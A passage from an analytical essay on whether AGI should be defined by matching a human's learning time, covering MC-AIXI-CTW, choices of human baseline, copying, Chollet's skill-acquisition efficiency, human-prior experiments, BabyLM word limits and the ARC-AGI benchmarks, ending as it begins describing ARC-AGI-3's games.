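Nobody can run AIXI to see how long it takes to learn a task, so the closest available evidence comes from MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It considers all prediction rules in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs, and gives simpler rules more weight. It chooses actions by simulating a sample of possible futures.

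The program wasn't given any rules and had to learn each game from its observations and rewards. It needed thousands of cycles to do well in the simplest mazes, hundreds of thousands in tic-tac-toe, and millions in Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of only three cards. In a version of Pac-Man that hid most of the maze, it improved steadily but still played imperfectly. A person can learn tic-tac-toe in a few games, but has years of prior knowledge that the program lacked. AIXI itself might need much less experience than this approximation, because a short program can state the rules of tic-tac-toe, while the approximation predicts from recent bits and has to learn many of the positions separately.

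## Should the bar be a smart human's learning time?

AIXI has no deadline for learning a task, and in some environments it never learns a simple task. The human-learning-time standard adds a deadline. For every task that a smart human can learn, a general system must reach the same level of skill in no more time than the human needs.

Let T(L, τ) be learner L's learning time on task τ, in a stated unit and up to a stated level of skill. If h is the human and S is the system, the requirement is

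T(S, τ) ≤ T(h, τ) for every task τ that h can learn.

A more capable human makes this harder in two ways: the system has more tasks to learn, and less time for each.

It isn't clear who first proposed the standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a LessWrong entry last updated in 2017, points out that people can learn a tremendous variety of new domains within their lifetimes. Yampolskiy (2020) reports in *Human ≠ AGI* that by 2020 Wikipedia defined AGI as the capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can, with no time limit. The ARC Prize Foundation comes closest to the standard in *ARC-AGI-3*, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Efficiency may include data, energy and computation as well as time, so this requirement is broader than learning time until someone specifies which to measure.

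### Which human?

The human could be one particular person, a typical member of some group, or whoever learns each task fastest. Suppose three people and a system learn three skills that are new to all of them, and take the following numbers of weeks.

| Learner | Bookkeeping | Welding | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 40 | 26 |
| Ben | 25 | 12 | 60 |
| Chloe | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Fastest person | 10 | 12 | 26 |
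| System | 18 | 25 | 28 |

The system meets the standard if Chloe sets the times, but Ana learns bookkeeping and Portuguese faster than the system does, and Ben learns welding faster. If the fastest person sets the time for each skill, the system fails in all three skills, but none of the three people would pass in every skill either.

The fastest time also depends on how many people take part. Suppose each standard deviation in learning time for a skill is a factor of 1.5. The fastest of 1,000 people would then typically need about a quarter of the median time, and the fastest of a million about a seventh. With enough people, the fastest learner would probably be someone who almost knew the skill already, such as a Spanish speaker learning Portuguese.

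*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a LessWrong post, objects to bars that nobody can clear and argues that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average human. This counts strongly against using the fastest person's learning time for each task. It also counts against using a smart human's, since an average person would be slower at many tasks. One solution is to treat the bar as sufficient for generality but not necessary, so that a person or system that falls short may still be general. Another is to use the median learning time of ordinary adults new to the task.

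### One task at a time or a whole career

Suppose there are 500 jobs, each of which takes a person a year to learn. Nobody could learn them all, because a working life of 45 years leaves time for at most 45. The standard could therefore mean several things:

- **Separately:** The system learns any one of the 500 jobs within a year, starting each time from the same state. It can forget the job before learning the next.
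- **In sequence:** The system learns any series of jobs that one person could learn in a career, and retains them as well as the person would.
- **All together:** The system learns all 500 jobs within one human career.

Learning jobs in sequence requires continual learning, which means gaining lasting new skills during use without losing old ones. This version seems closest to what people mean when they call a person a fast learner, and Yudkowsky's remark about lifetimes suggests it too. Learning each job separately is much easier to test, but a system with no lasting memory could pass.

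No person could learn all 500 jobs, but 500 copies of a program might learn them in a single year if each copy learned one. Yampolskiy notes that people can't easily combine their skills in one person, whereas AI systems could in theory combine theirs. Sending each request to the right copy would be enough for many purposes. But a customer who needs tax advice in Portuguese needs two skills at once, and two copies with one skill each may not be able to replace an adviser who has both.

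### How well the task must be learned

As with the two letter-sorting learners, the result can depend on the level of skill the examiner chooses. If learner B were the person and learner A the system, the system would pass at 70% accuracy and fail at 90%. The strictest solution is to require the system to reach *every* level that the person does, and at least as quickly. For most jobs, it would be more practical to use the level at which an employer lets a new worker do the job unsupervised.

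### Definitions based on what a system can do

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a definition requires a system to do tasks or to learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

The best-known definitions of AGI describe what a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues (2024) require performance at or above human level on a wide range of tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Some definitions use money instead of tasks. According to lecture slides from the University of Central Florida, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly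 defined AGI as a system that could earn OpenAI's earliest investors at least $100 billion in profits.

Luke Muehlhauser compared several tests for AGI in *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He favored the employment test, proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which a system passes if it could completely automate economically important jobs. Muehlhauser suggested making a standard list of jobs and giving the system a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's license.

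He admitted this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he thought many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them, given a lifetime to train for each. He also expected a general system to train itself in all the skills much faster than people could. In effect, he used the ability to do many jobs as evidence of the ability to learn them.

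That evidence is weaker if developers know the list in advance, because they can use training data to give the system skill at each job, as Chollet warns. Nilsson himself noted that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. A system that can do every job on today's list might therefore be unable to do those on an updated list.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that examiners would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks, whereas a definition based on learning has an obvious metric, the speed of adaptation. This overstates the difference. An examiner can test a random sample of jobs to estimate how many a system can do. The speed of adaptation depends on the task, the level of skill and the unit, so measuring it also requires a sample of tasks.

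The boundary between doing and learning isn't sharp. Hendrycks and colleagues include memory for new information among the abilities they score, and a real job usually involves facts that a newcomer has to find out. Muehlhauser discusses one test that is close to the human-learning-time standard. The researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012 that a robot would count as an AGI if it could enroll at a university, take classes the way humans do, and earn a degree. This sets a time limit of a few years. But the test might be a poor measure of learning today, because a model that had already read the textbooks could pass many of the exams without learning anything in class.

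### Learning speed without a human deadline

*What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) defines intelligence as adaptation. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. The definition also covers how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses. Bennett describes an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system has to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance exploring with acting on what it knows.

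Comparing a system with a human scientist avoids some problems with a list of jobs, because a scientist works on questions that nobody can yet answer. No human learning time exists for those questions, so it can't be used to set a deadline. But comparing sets of tasks doesn't rank every pair of systems. If one system can repair engines but not translate poetry, and another can do the reverse, neither is more adaptable. Bennett calls human-level definitions human-centered and complains that there are too many ways to measure them. The comparison with a human scientist seems open to the same complaint.

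Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Because fast learning depends on good assumptions about the world, they recommend self-supervised learning (learning from the structure of unlabeled data) and models that predict the consequences of actions. They don't require any particular architecture.

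The SAI paper rejects Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. Systems that improve by playing against themselves or exploring simulations can surpass people without imitating them, so a human baseline may be a poor guide to the best approach. SAI still uses human skill as the level to exceed, but it drops the human time limit. A system that took 1,000 years to surpass people at each task would fit the definition's wording, although it would score very badly on the metric.

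| Definition | What the system must achieve | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No stated limit |
| Employment test | Be able to automate important jobs | No stated limit |
| Robot college student | Earn a university degree | Length of the course |
| Artificial scientist | Adapt as generally as a human scientist | Faster is better, no stated limit |
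| SAI | Learn to exceed humans, and learn useful tasks beyond them | Faster is better, no stated limit |
| Human-learning-time standard | Learn whatever a smart human can learn | No more than the human needs |

Goldfeder and colleagues say a good definition must describe something possible, be consistent, and allow people to measure progress. The human-learning-time standard does fairly well on all three, except that they would object to calling a system "general" on the grounds that it matches humans.

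### Are humans general?

That objection led to a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote the paper, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he considers human intelligence highly specialized and its generality an illusion. He thinks people play chess badly, for example, because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

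Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains are approximately Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer that can run any program. A system with this architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build 747s.

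Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems even if Hassabis is right about Turing machines. For example, if a chess program checks a million positions in a second, a person checking one per second would need more than 11 days without a break to do the same work.

Yampolskiy quotes a more interesting example from LeCun. Each eye's optic nerve connects it to the brain with about a million fibers. Suppose a surgeon cut one of an infant's optic nerves and attached a device that permanently shuffled its fibers. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people through that eye. The number of possible shuffles has more than five million digits, but a computer would not have to try them one by one. Neighboring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so it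 could recover much of the layout by finding which fibers tend to be active together. Nobody has tried this on a child, so LeCun's claim is a prediction, but it is a plausible example of a task that suits some learners and not human brains.

Chollet gives a less drastic example in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He notes that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but much worse at finding the *longest* route, where they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next.

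Much of the dispute is about how much time a learner can take and still count as "general". Hassabis may well be right that people could learn almost anything with unlimited time, memory and data, but LeCun is right that there is much they can't learn within the limits of an actual life. The human-learning-time standard is the same whoever is right, because it is based on the tasks people do learn and the time they take to learn them. If LeCun is right, though, "general" is a poor name for a system that meets the standard.

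Hassabis's argument about humans also doesn't match his definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him describing AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can do, but he defended human generality by pointing to what people can *learn*.

Hassabis and LeCun agree more about current systems. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun did not think large language models would lead to human-level intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

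### Why use a human's pace?

The best reason to use a smart human's learning time is that people show the standard can be met. No system can do every task at first sight, and nobody can build AIXI, but human brains learn new jobs at a human pace all the time. This argument supports a standard based on one person or a typical person, but not one based on the fastest learner for each task, which perhaps no single brain could meet.

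A finite deadline also makes the claim testable. If a person learns to operate a crane in six weeks, an examiner knows after six weeks whether the system has failed. Without a deadline, its developers could always ask for more time. Success is harder to prove, because even if a system passes all 60 tasks chosen at random, the examiner can be 95% confident only that it would fail at most about 5% of the tasks in the pool.

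Employers likewise seldom expect a new employee to do the whole job on the first day, but they do expect the employee to learn it within a reasonable period. A human's pace is still arbitrary, since evolution could have made people learn twice as fast or twice as slowly, but courses, trial periods and supervisors' schedules are all designed for people who learn at roughly that pace. A system that needs ten times as long would not fit into them, even if it eventually did excellent work.

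### Slow learners that can be copied

The most serious objection to the standard is that learning speed may matter much less for software than for people. Every human worker has to learn the job, but once a system has learned it, the owner can copy the system.

Suppose a person learns a job in six weeks and a system takes ten years. Each new position requires another six weeks of human learning, but the system spends the same ten years however many positions it fills. The system therefore needs less total learning time if there are at least 87 positions. For 10,000 positions, people would spend over 1,100 years learning. A system that badly fails the human-learning-time standard could then take over the whole occupation.

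Copies can also shorten the learning itself. If 520 copies practice at the same time and pool what they learn, they can collect ten years' experience in a week. This won't work if each attempt depends on the result of the one before, or if the system can't combine the copies' experience.

One reply is that jobs change. If the old skill becomes useless every *D* weeks and a learner needs *T* weeks to catch up, the learner can do the job 1 − *T*/*D* of the time, or never if *T* ≥ *D*.

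| The job changes every | Person (6 weeks) | System (26 weeks) | System (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | over 99% | 98% | 50% |
| year | 88% | 50% | never |
| 3 months | 54% | never | never |

Making more copies of the slow systems doesn't help if each copy is out of date. Most jobs change less completely than the table assumes, so it exaggerates the problem. But many jobs depend on local facts, such as a manager's habits or a client's preferences. A copy from one office would still have to learn these facts in the next, which might take a slow learner years.

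Slow learning can also be a sign of narrow learning. Bennett argues that, other things being equal, a learner who needs fewer examples will cope better with unusual cases. If two learners both learn to fix tables from the same three examples, the more sample-efficient one should also be able to fix something the other can't, such as a chair. Making 10,000 copies of the narrower learner wouldn't help, because none of them could fix the chair either.

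These replies show why speed matters for a *general* system, but they don't fully answer the objection. Someone who wants to predict effects on employment should care most about which jobs systems can do and at what cost. Systems that learn slowly may still affect employment a great deal, because developers can copy them once they have learned. The human-learning-time standard is instead suited to judging whether a system could handle work that nobody prepared it for.

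### Tasks that no human can learn

The standard gives a system no credit for learning things that people can't. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter look for a concept of intelligence that applies to all kinds of systems, and they warn that human tests can be misleading. For example, memory and arithmetic tasks once seemed to measure intelligence but are trivial for a machine.

Yampolskiy lists several things that AI systems could do by 2020 but people probably can't learn, such as working out a password from the sound of typing or telling from an image of a retina whether someone smokes. People would run out of time to learn other tasks, since a person who saw one example per second and never slept would see only 3.8 billion examples in 120 years. Yampolskiy concludes that humans are not general intelligences, because he calls an agent general only if it can learn anything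 that another agent can.

A defender of the standard can reply that it is meant as a minimum. A system that learns everything a smart human can is already very general, and researchers can measure its other abilities separately. This reply works for deciding whether a system passes, but the standard still can't be used to compare two systems that both pass. If only one of them can also learn to read retinas, the two are equal under the standard, but that system would rank higher under SAI.

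It also isn't always clear which tasks people can learn. Yampolskiy is thinking of people without computers. Someone with a computer and enough labeled retina images could train a program to tell which patients smoke, and it is debatable whether that person would have learned the task. Anyone using the standard therefore has to say which tools the human may use.

### Skills that take ten years

Training as a surgeon can take ten years or more. If the system gets the same amount of time, its examiners might have to wait a decade for a result, and by then its developers would have replaced it many times.

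They could compare it with human trainees after, for example, one year and three years. But learning curves can cross, so a system that is behind in the first year may be ahead by the tenth. A better test would divide surgery into skills that take weeks or months to learn, such as stitching a wound or reading a scan, and compare learning times on each. A system that was much slower than trainees to learn most of these skills would be unlikely to catch up on the whole job. Passing every part would also be good evidence, but it would not prove that the system could combine the skills in an emergency.

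Some of what a surgeon knows also comes from rare cases. If a complication occurs once in 1,000 operations, a surgeon who does 200 a year will see it about twice in ten years. If 100 hospitals each used a copy of an AI system that operated at the same rate, and the copies shared their experience, the system could see the complication twice in about five weeks. It would learn about 100 times as fast as the surgeon in calendar time, but it would need just as many operations.

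## How can human and machine learning time be compared fairly?

Whether a surgeon or a surgical system with 100 copies learns faster depends on the unit used to measure learning time. It also depends on when we start counting, because both learned a great deal before their first operation.

### When the clock starts

An adult starts a new task with evolved abilities, a childhood of handling objects and talking to people, and usually a dozen years of school, while a model starts with its pretraining. A comparison can count learning time only from first contact with the task, or it can also include everything that came before.

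Employers have good reason to count learning time from first contact with the task. Someone hiring a bookkeeper wants to know how long the training will take, not how long the applicant took to learn to read. Early learning also helps with thousands of later tasks, so it makes little sense to count all of it towards one. Suppose two people have each been awake for 16 hours a day until age 18, or about 105,000 hours, and one then learns bookkeeping in 400 hours and the other in 800. Counted from birth, the slower learner takes only 0.4% longer, which hides the fact that the employer has to train that person for twice as long.

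But if the clock starts at first contact with the task, developers can do most of the teaching beforehand. A model that saw thousands of sets of accounts in pretraining might need no further time to learn bookkeeping, which would be little evidence of how fast it could learn anything else. The same is true of an applicant who has secretly worked as a bookkeeper. Counting from first contact therefore measures learning only if the task is new to the learner, which is harder to check for a model than for a person.

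Counting all experience suits the scientific question of how much a learner can do with the information it has received. On this count, today's models are extremely slow learners. For people, it is hard to decide where to stop counting. If evolution counts as experience, the total includes the lives of millions of generations of ancestors. Chollet argues that evolution can't have passed on a vast store of knowledge. Natural selection adds information to genes very slowly, and only about features of the world that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. People share most of this inherited knowledge, such as a basic understanding of objects, with other animals. It doesn't include skills like bookkeeping, but even a little knowledge of the right kind can save a lot of learning time.

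### A game without familiar cues

The Frostbite comparison between people and DQN couldn't show how much of people's advantage came from what they already knew. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured some of the effect of this knowledge by changing how a game looked. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players were told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. Every version had the same goal and shortest route, and a different group of 120 people played each one.

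| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers look like treats, and the key and door look like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
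| Objects are plain blocks hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for saved players a few minutes. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. The more general knowledge that things which stand out are worth investigating saved even more time. The 20 minutes in the last row is probably too low, because the game had a 30-minute limit and many people gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay.

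Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent, using a smaller game that the agent could manage. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another 40 played a version with unfamiliar textures and took two minutes and 6,500 actions. The agent needed about 4 million actions for either version, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed for the first and about 600 times as many as they needed for the second. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, they would have needed about 33,000 actions, and the agent would still have needed 120 times as many.

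That remaining factor doesn't measure only how well people learn, because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left, and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they had great trouble finishing it even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The agent had some built-in assumptions too. It took nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its network is designed to treat similar patterns alike. The agent is also old, and later systems learn Atari games from far less play.

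Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another simple game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal, and walked straight to her. An agent that moved at random found rewards hidden elsewhere and collected almost four times as much as they did.

### Words heard and words read

Counting all of a learner's input is easiest to attempt for language, since researchers can estimate how many words a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts the upper limit at 30 to 40 million by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million by age 13, within a range of 50 to 200 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age.

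These estimates aren't fully consistent, but their differences are tiny compared with the gap between people and language models, which developers routinely train on trillions of words. Two trillion words is 20,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 15,000 years to read them.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child gets. Its main categories limit training text to 100 million or 10 million words. One of its tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%.

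Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the best results are 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 74% for a small conventional model after about 230 billion words. A better training method can apparently replace a great deal of text, at least for this kind of grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but worse than people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

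These models still do poorly on harder grammar. Bazin and colleagues describe a test of the rare constructions that linguists cite to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It was barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Children reach roughly adult grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Progress may also be slowing. In 2025, no challenge entry in the 100-million-word category beat the organizers' baselines on overall scores. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules, which keep both word limits and add a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

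Total word counts also hide the fact that children become faster learners. Frank fitted a model of word learning to parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. In simplified form,

odds that a child of age *t* says a given word = c · *t*^κ,

where *c* depends on the child and the word. If κ were 1, the odds would double whenever the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates run from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ = 11, the odds more than double between 12 and 13 months. When he trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding values stayed around 1. He can't yet say how much of the children's acceleration comes from maturing brains and how much from using familiar words to work out new ones. Parents' reports also partly reflect how talkative a child is.

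Large language models acquire a fast way of learning, called in-context learning, but apparently only after training on many more words than a child hears. Charpentier and colleagues could not get robust in-context learning from models trained within the BabyLM limits. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Pretraining therefore gives a model both knowledge and the ability to learn quickly, and the model benefits from both when its learning time is counted only from first contact with a task.

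Hearing a word and reading one are different experiences. A child who hears "cup" can often see one, reach for it and get an answer from a parent. Models, however, usually go over the same text several times. The early BabyLM rounds didn't limit these repetitions, on the grounds that people can return to their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers gave no evidence for this comparison, and that a model which reads 100 million words ten times has had far more exposure than a child. Since 2025, the rules have allowed at most ten passes. But they don't limit computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so an entry can train on very few words and still use a great deal of computation.

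### Clock time, experience and cost

In an invented example, an online shop wants a person or an AI system to handle refund requests and decide 95% of them correctly. A trainee handles five requests an hour, earns $25 an hour, and reaches the standard after 400 requests. The AI system runs as 50 copies that share everything they learn. Each copy takes six minutes per request and uses 30 cents' worth of computation, and the system reaches the standard after 20,000 requests.

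| | Trainee | System |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 80 working hours | 40 hours |
| Experience | 400 requests | 20,000 requests |
| Cost of learning | $2,000 | $6,000 |

The system learns twice as fast as the trainee if only hours spent learning are counted. In calendar time it is about seven times as fast, because it runs continuously while the trainee's hours are spread over two working weeks. The system also needs 50 times as much experience and costs three times as much.

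All three figures are correct, and which one matters depends on what is scarce. If the shop receives only 200 requests a day, the system needs 100 days to receive its 20,000, so it also takes longer than the trainee in clock time. If both learners get a fifth of their practice requests wrong, the trainee upsets 80 customers and the system 4,000. Chollet suggests that learning from less information often reduces energy use and risk as well. Experience is therefore usually the best single unit for work with real customers, patients or machines. It matters much less for tasks such as chess, where a computer can easily generate as many games as it needs.

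Clock time and cost are also less stable. The owner could halve the clock time by running 100 copies, if requests arrived quickly enough and the system learned just as well from larger batches. If the price of computation fell by two-thirds, the system would cost as much to train as the trainee, but it would not be a better learner than before. Computation itself is a good unit for comparing two programs, but nobody knows how to measure the trainee's brain activity in that unit.

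### Copies, simulations and thinking time

Each of the 50 copies handles 400 requests, as many as the trainee. It would be misleading for the developer to advertise a system that learns from 400 requests per copy, because every copy benefits from all 20,000. A fair human equivalent would be 50 trainees who compare notes after every request. If the copies didn't share anything, each would be a separate learner, and 400 would be the right number for a typical copy. Even then, the developer shouldn't run 50 copies and report only the fastest.

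Simulated practice raises a similar problem. Suppose the system handles 1,000 real requests and 19,000 invented ones. If it invented them itself, using only what it learned from the real ones, they contain no new information about customers. Practicing on them is like a trainee going over the day's work, so it should count as computation and not as experience. If someone else built a simulator from the shop's records to produce the requests, the simulator contains information about customers that the system would otherwise have had to discover. That information should count either as experience or as prior knowledge.

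The first BabyLM round made the same distinction. Text from a language model didn't count toward the word limit if the model had trained only on the competition's own text. Charpentier and colleagues later allowed an outside model to act as a teacher, but counted its words toward the limit.

A learner can also replace experience with thought. Suppose the system spends ten times as long on each request and reaches the standard after 2,000 requests instead of 20,000. It still takes 40 hours and costs $6,000, but it now needs only five times as much experience as the trainee. Measured in requests, it has improved tenfold without using any less computation, so a result measured in actions, such as a score on ARC-AGI-3, is easier to interpret if the examiner also reports the time and computation used.

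Even actions can be counted in different ways. The players in Dubey and colleagues' smaller game made about 3,000 actions in a minute, or 50 a second. People can't make decisions that fast, so the count probably includes one held key as many actions. At the same rate, the agent's 4 million actions would take about 22 hours. Counting decisions instead would make the human total much smaller and might change its ratio to the agent's.

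### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's 2019 measure combines what a learner starts with and what it receives afterwards. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × G / (P + E)].

Value is how much the examiner cares about the task, and skill is the level the learner has to reach. The full formula also averages over the courses of training a learner might go through, and lowers the score of learners that reach the required level only some of the time.

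The other three terms depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task to the required standard.

- P, for priors, is the fraction of *S* that the learner's initial state already supplies. If K(*S*) is the length of *S*, and K(*S* | start) is the length of the shortest program that could produce *S* from a full copy of the learner's initial state, then P = [K(*S*) − K(*S* | start)] / K(*S*).
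- E, for experience, is the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step of training, added up over all the steps and divided by K(*S*). Information that the learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.
- G, for generalization difficulty, is the fraction of *S* still missing when one combines the learner's initial state with the simplest program that would have been perfect in training. It is zero if nothing in the test calls for more than the training did.

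Suppose *S* is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 500 of those bits, and training supplies 300 more. The other 200 concern situations that never came up in training, so G is 0.2. With value and skill both set to 1, the first learner scores 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25 if it absorbs the training immediately. If the second has to see everything four times, its E is 1.2 and it scores 0.2 / (0.5 + 1.2) ≈ 0.12.

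This formula addresses the problem of when to start counting learning time by including pretraining only as far as it helps with the task. Having read about botany barely lowers a model's score for learning bookkeeping, just as having learned to swim barely lowers a person's. The formula doesn't count clock time, computation, energy or risk, although Chollet suggests that researchers could add terms for them.

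A system that already contains the whole solution to a task has a G of zero, so it scores zero on that task. By this measure, a model that could do every human job without further learning would have no intelligence, even though employers would find it very useful. The measure is about learning, so it shouldn't be used to judge what a system is worth.

Nobody can calculate the score for a realistic task. No program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of everything, and compressing a program gives only an upper bound on its complexity. Nobody knows the shortest program that does bookkeeping well. Calculating P would also require a complete description of the learner's initial state, which is a file for a model but would include the state of the brain for a person. The examiner also has to choose the values and the required skill levels, and reasonable examiners could disagree.

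Chollet accepts that measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical, so he recommends comparing learners whose prior knowledge is as similar as possible, on tasks they can all learn and at a level of skill they can all reach. The learner that reaches that level with the least experience is then the most intelligent. His own puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), follow this advice. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how to transform a colored grid, 3.3 on average, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and other acquired knowledge, and neither the solver nor its developers should have seen them before.

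The advice is hard to apply to current models. Chollet wrote that systems should not take a test if they have more extensive priors than it assumes, and a model pretrained on trillions of words has far more knowledge than the puzzles assume. Any adult does too, but the puzzles' design makes an adult's schooling of little use, whereas it is hard to know what in a model's pretraining might help. Success still shows that a model can solve the puzzles, but it is weaker evidence of how efficiently the model learns.

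### Human priors as the reference point

Chollet's ARC tests assume knowledge that people probably have from birth, and critics of human-centered measures object to this. Legg and Hutter, for example, wanted a single scale for every kind of agent. A machine with no built-in notion of solid objects might learn quickly from radio signals or market prices, but it would do badly on ARC because it would first have to discover what an object is.

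Chollet replies that intelligence must always be measured over some range of tasks, and that researchers can currently assess it meaningfully only over the tasks people care about. He doesn't deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or be valuable. He also points out that every learner needs some prior assumptions, so a test with no priors isn't possible.

This is a good defense of using human tasks, but it doesn't fully justify using human priors. In principle, an examiner could set human tasks, let each learner bring whatever it knows, and correct the score for that knowledge, as the formula does. The reason to fix the priors in advance is that nobody can calculate this correction in practice. Dubey and colleagues' results give some support to Chollet's choice of priors. Hiding which things were objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects were for, and infants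 seem to have a basic notion of objects by two months. But psychologists have not settled the full list of what people know from birth. A test that relies on something missing from the list could favor people or machines without anyone noticing.

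## Do current systems learn unfamiliar tasks as fast as people?

The best AI systems now learn short, unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer actions than a typical person who finishes them. As recently as March 2026, the best models could hardly play these games. Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. The benchmark measures learning time in actions, not in clock time or computation.

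### Two sets of still puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 has two forerunners. ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, is a set of colored-grid puzzles that take people about 30 seconds each on average. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format. Its puzzles require more steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. A puzzle can still be hard, though. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, discusses a case in which only two to five of nine people found the intended answer.

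In 2020, the winner of the first ARC competition solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By November 2026, the best commercial model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

These scores may reflect practice as much as fast learning. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the new benchmark, describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers, and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of practice, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that color code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

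### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models, whose developers must agree not to keep the data. It calls these games semi-private because they could still leak. The other 55 are for its competition.

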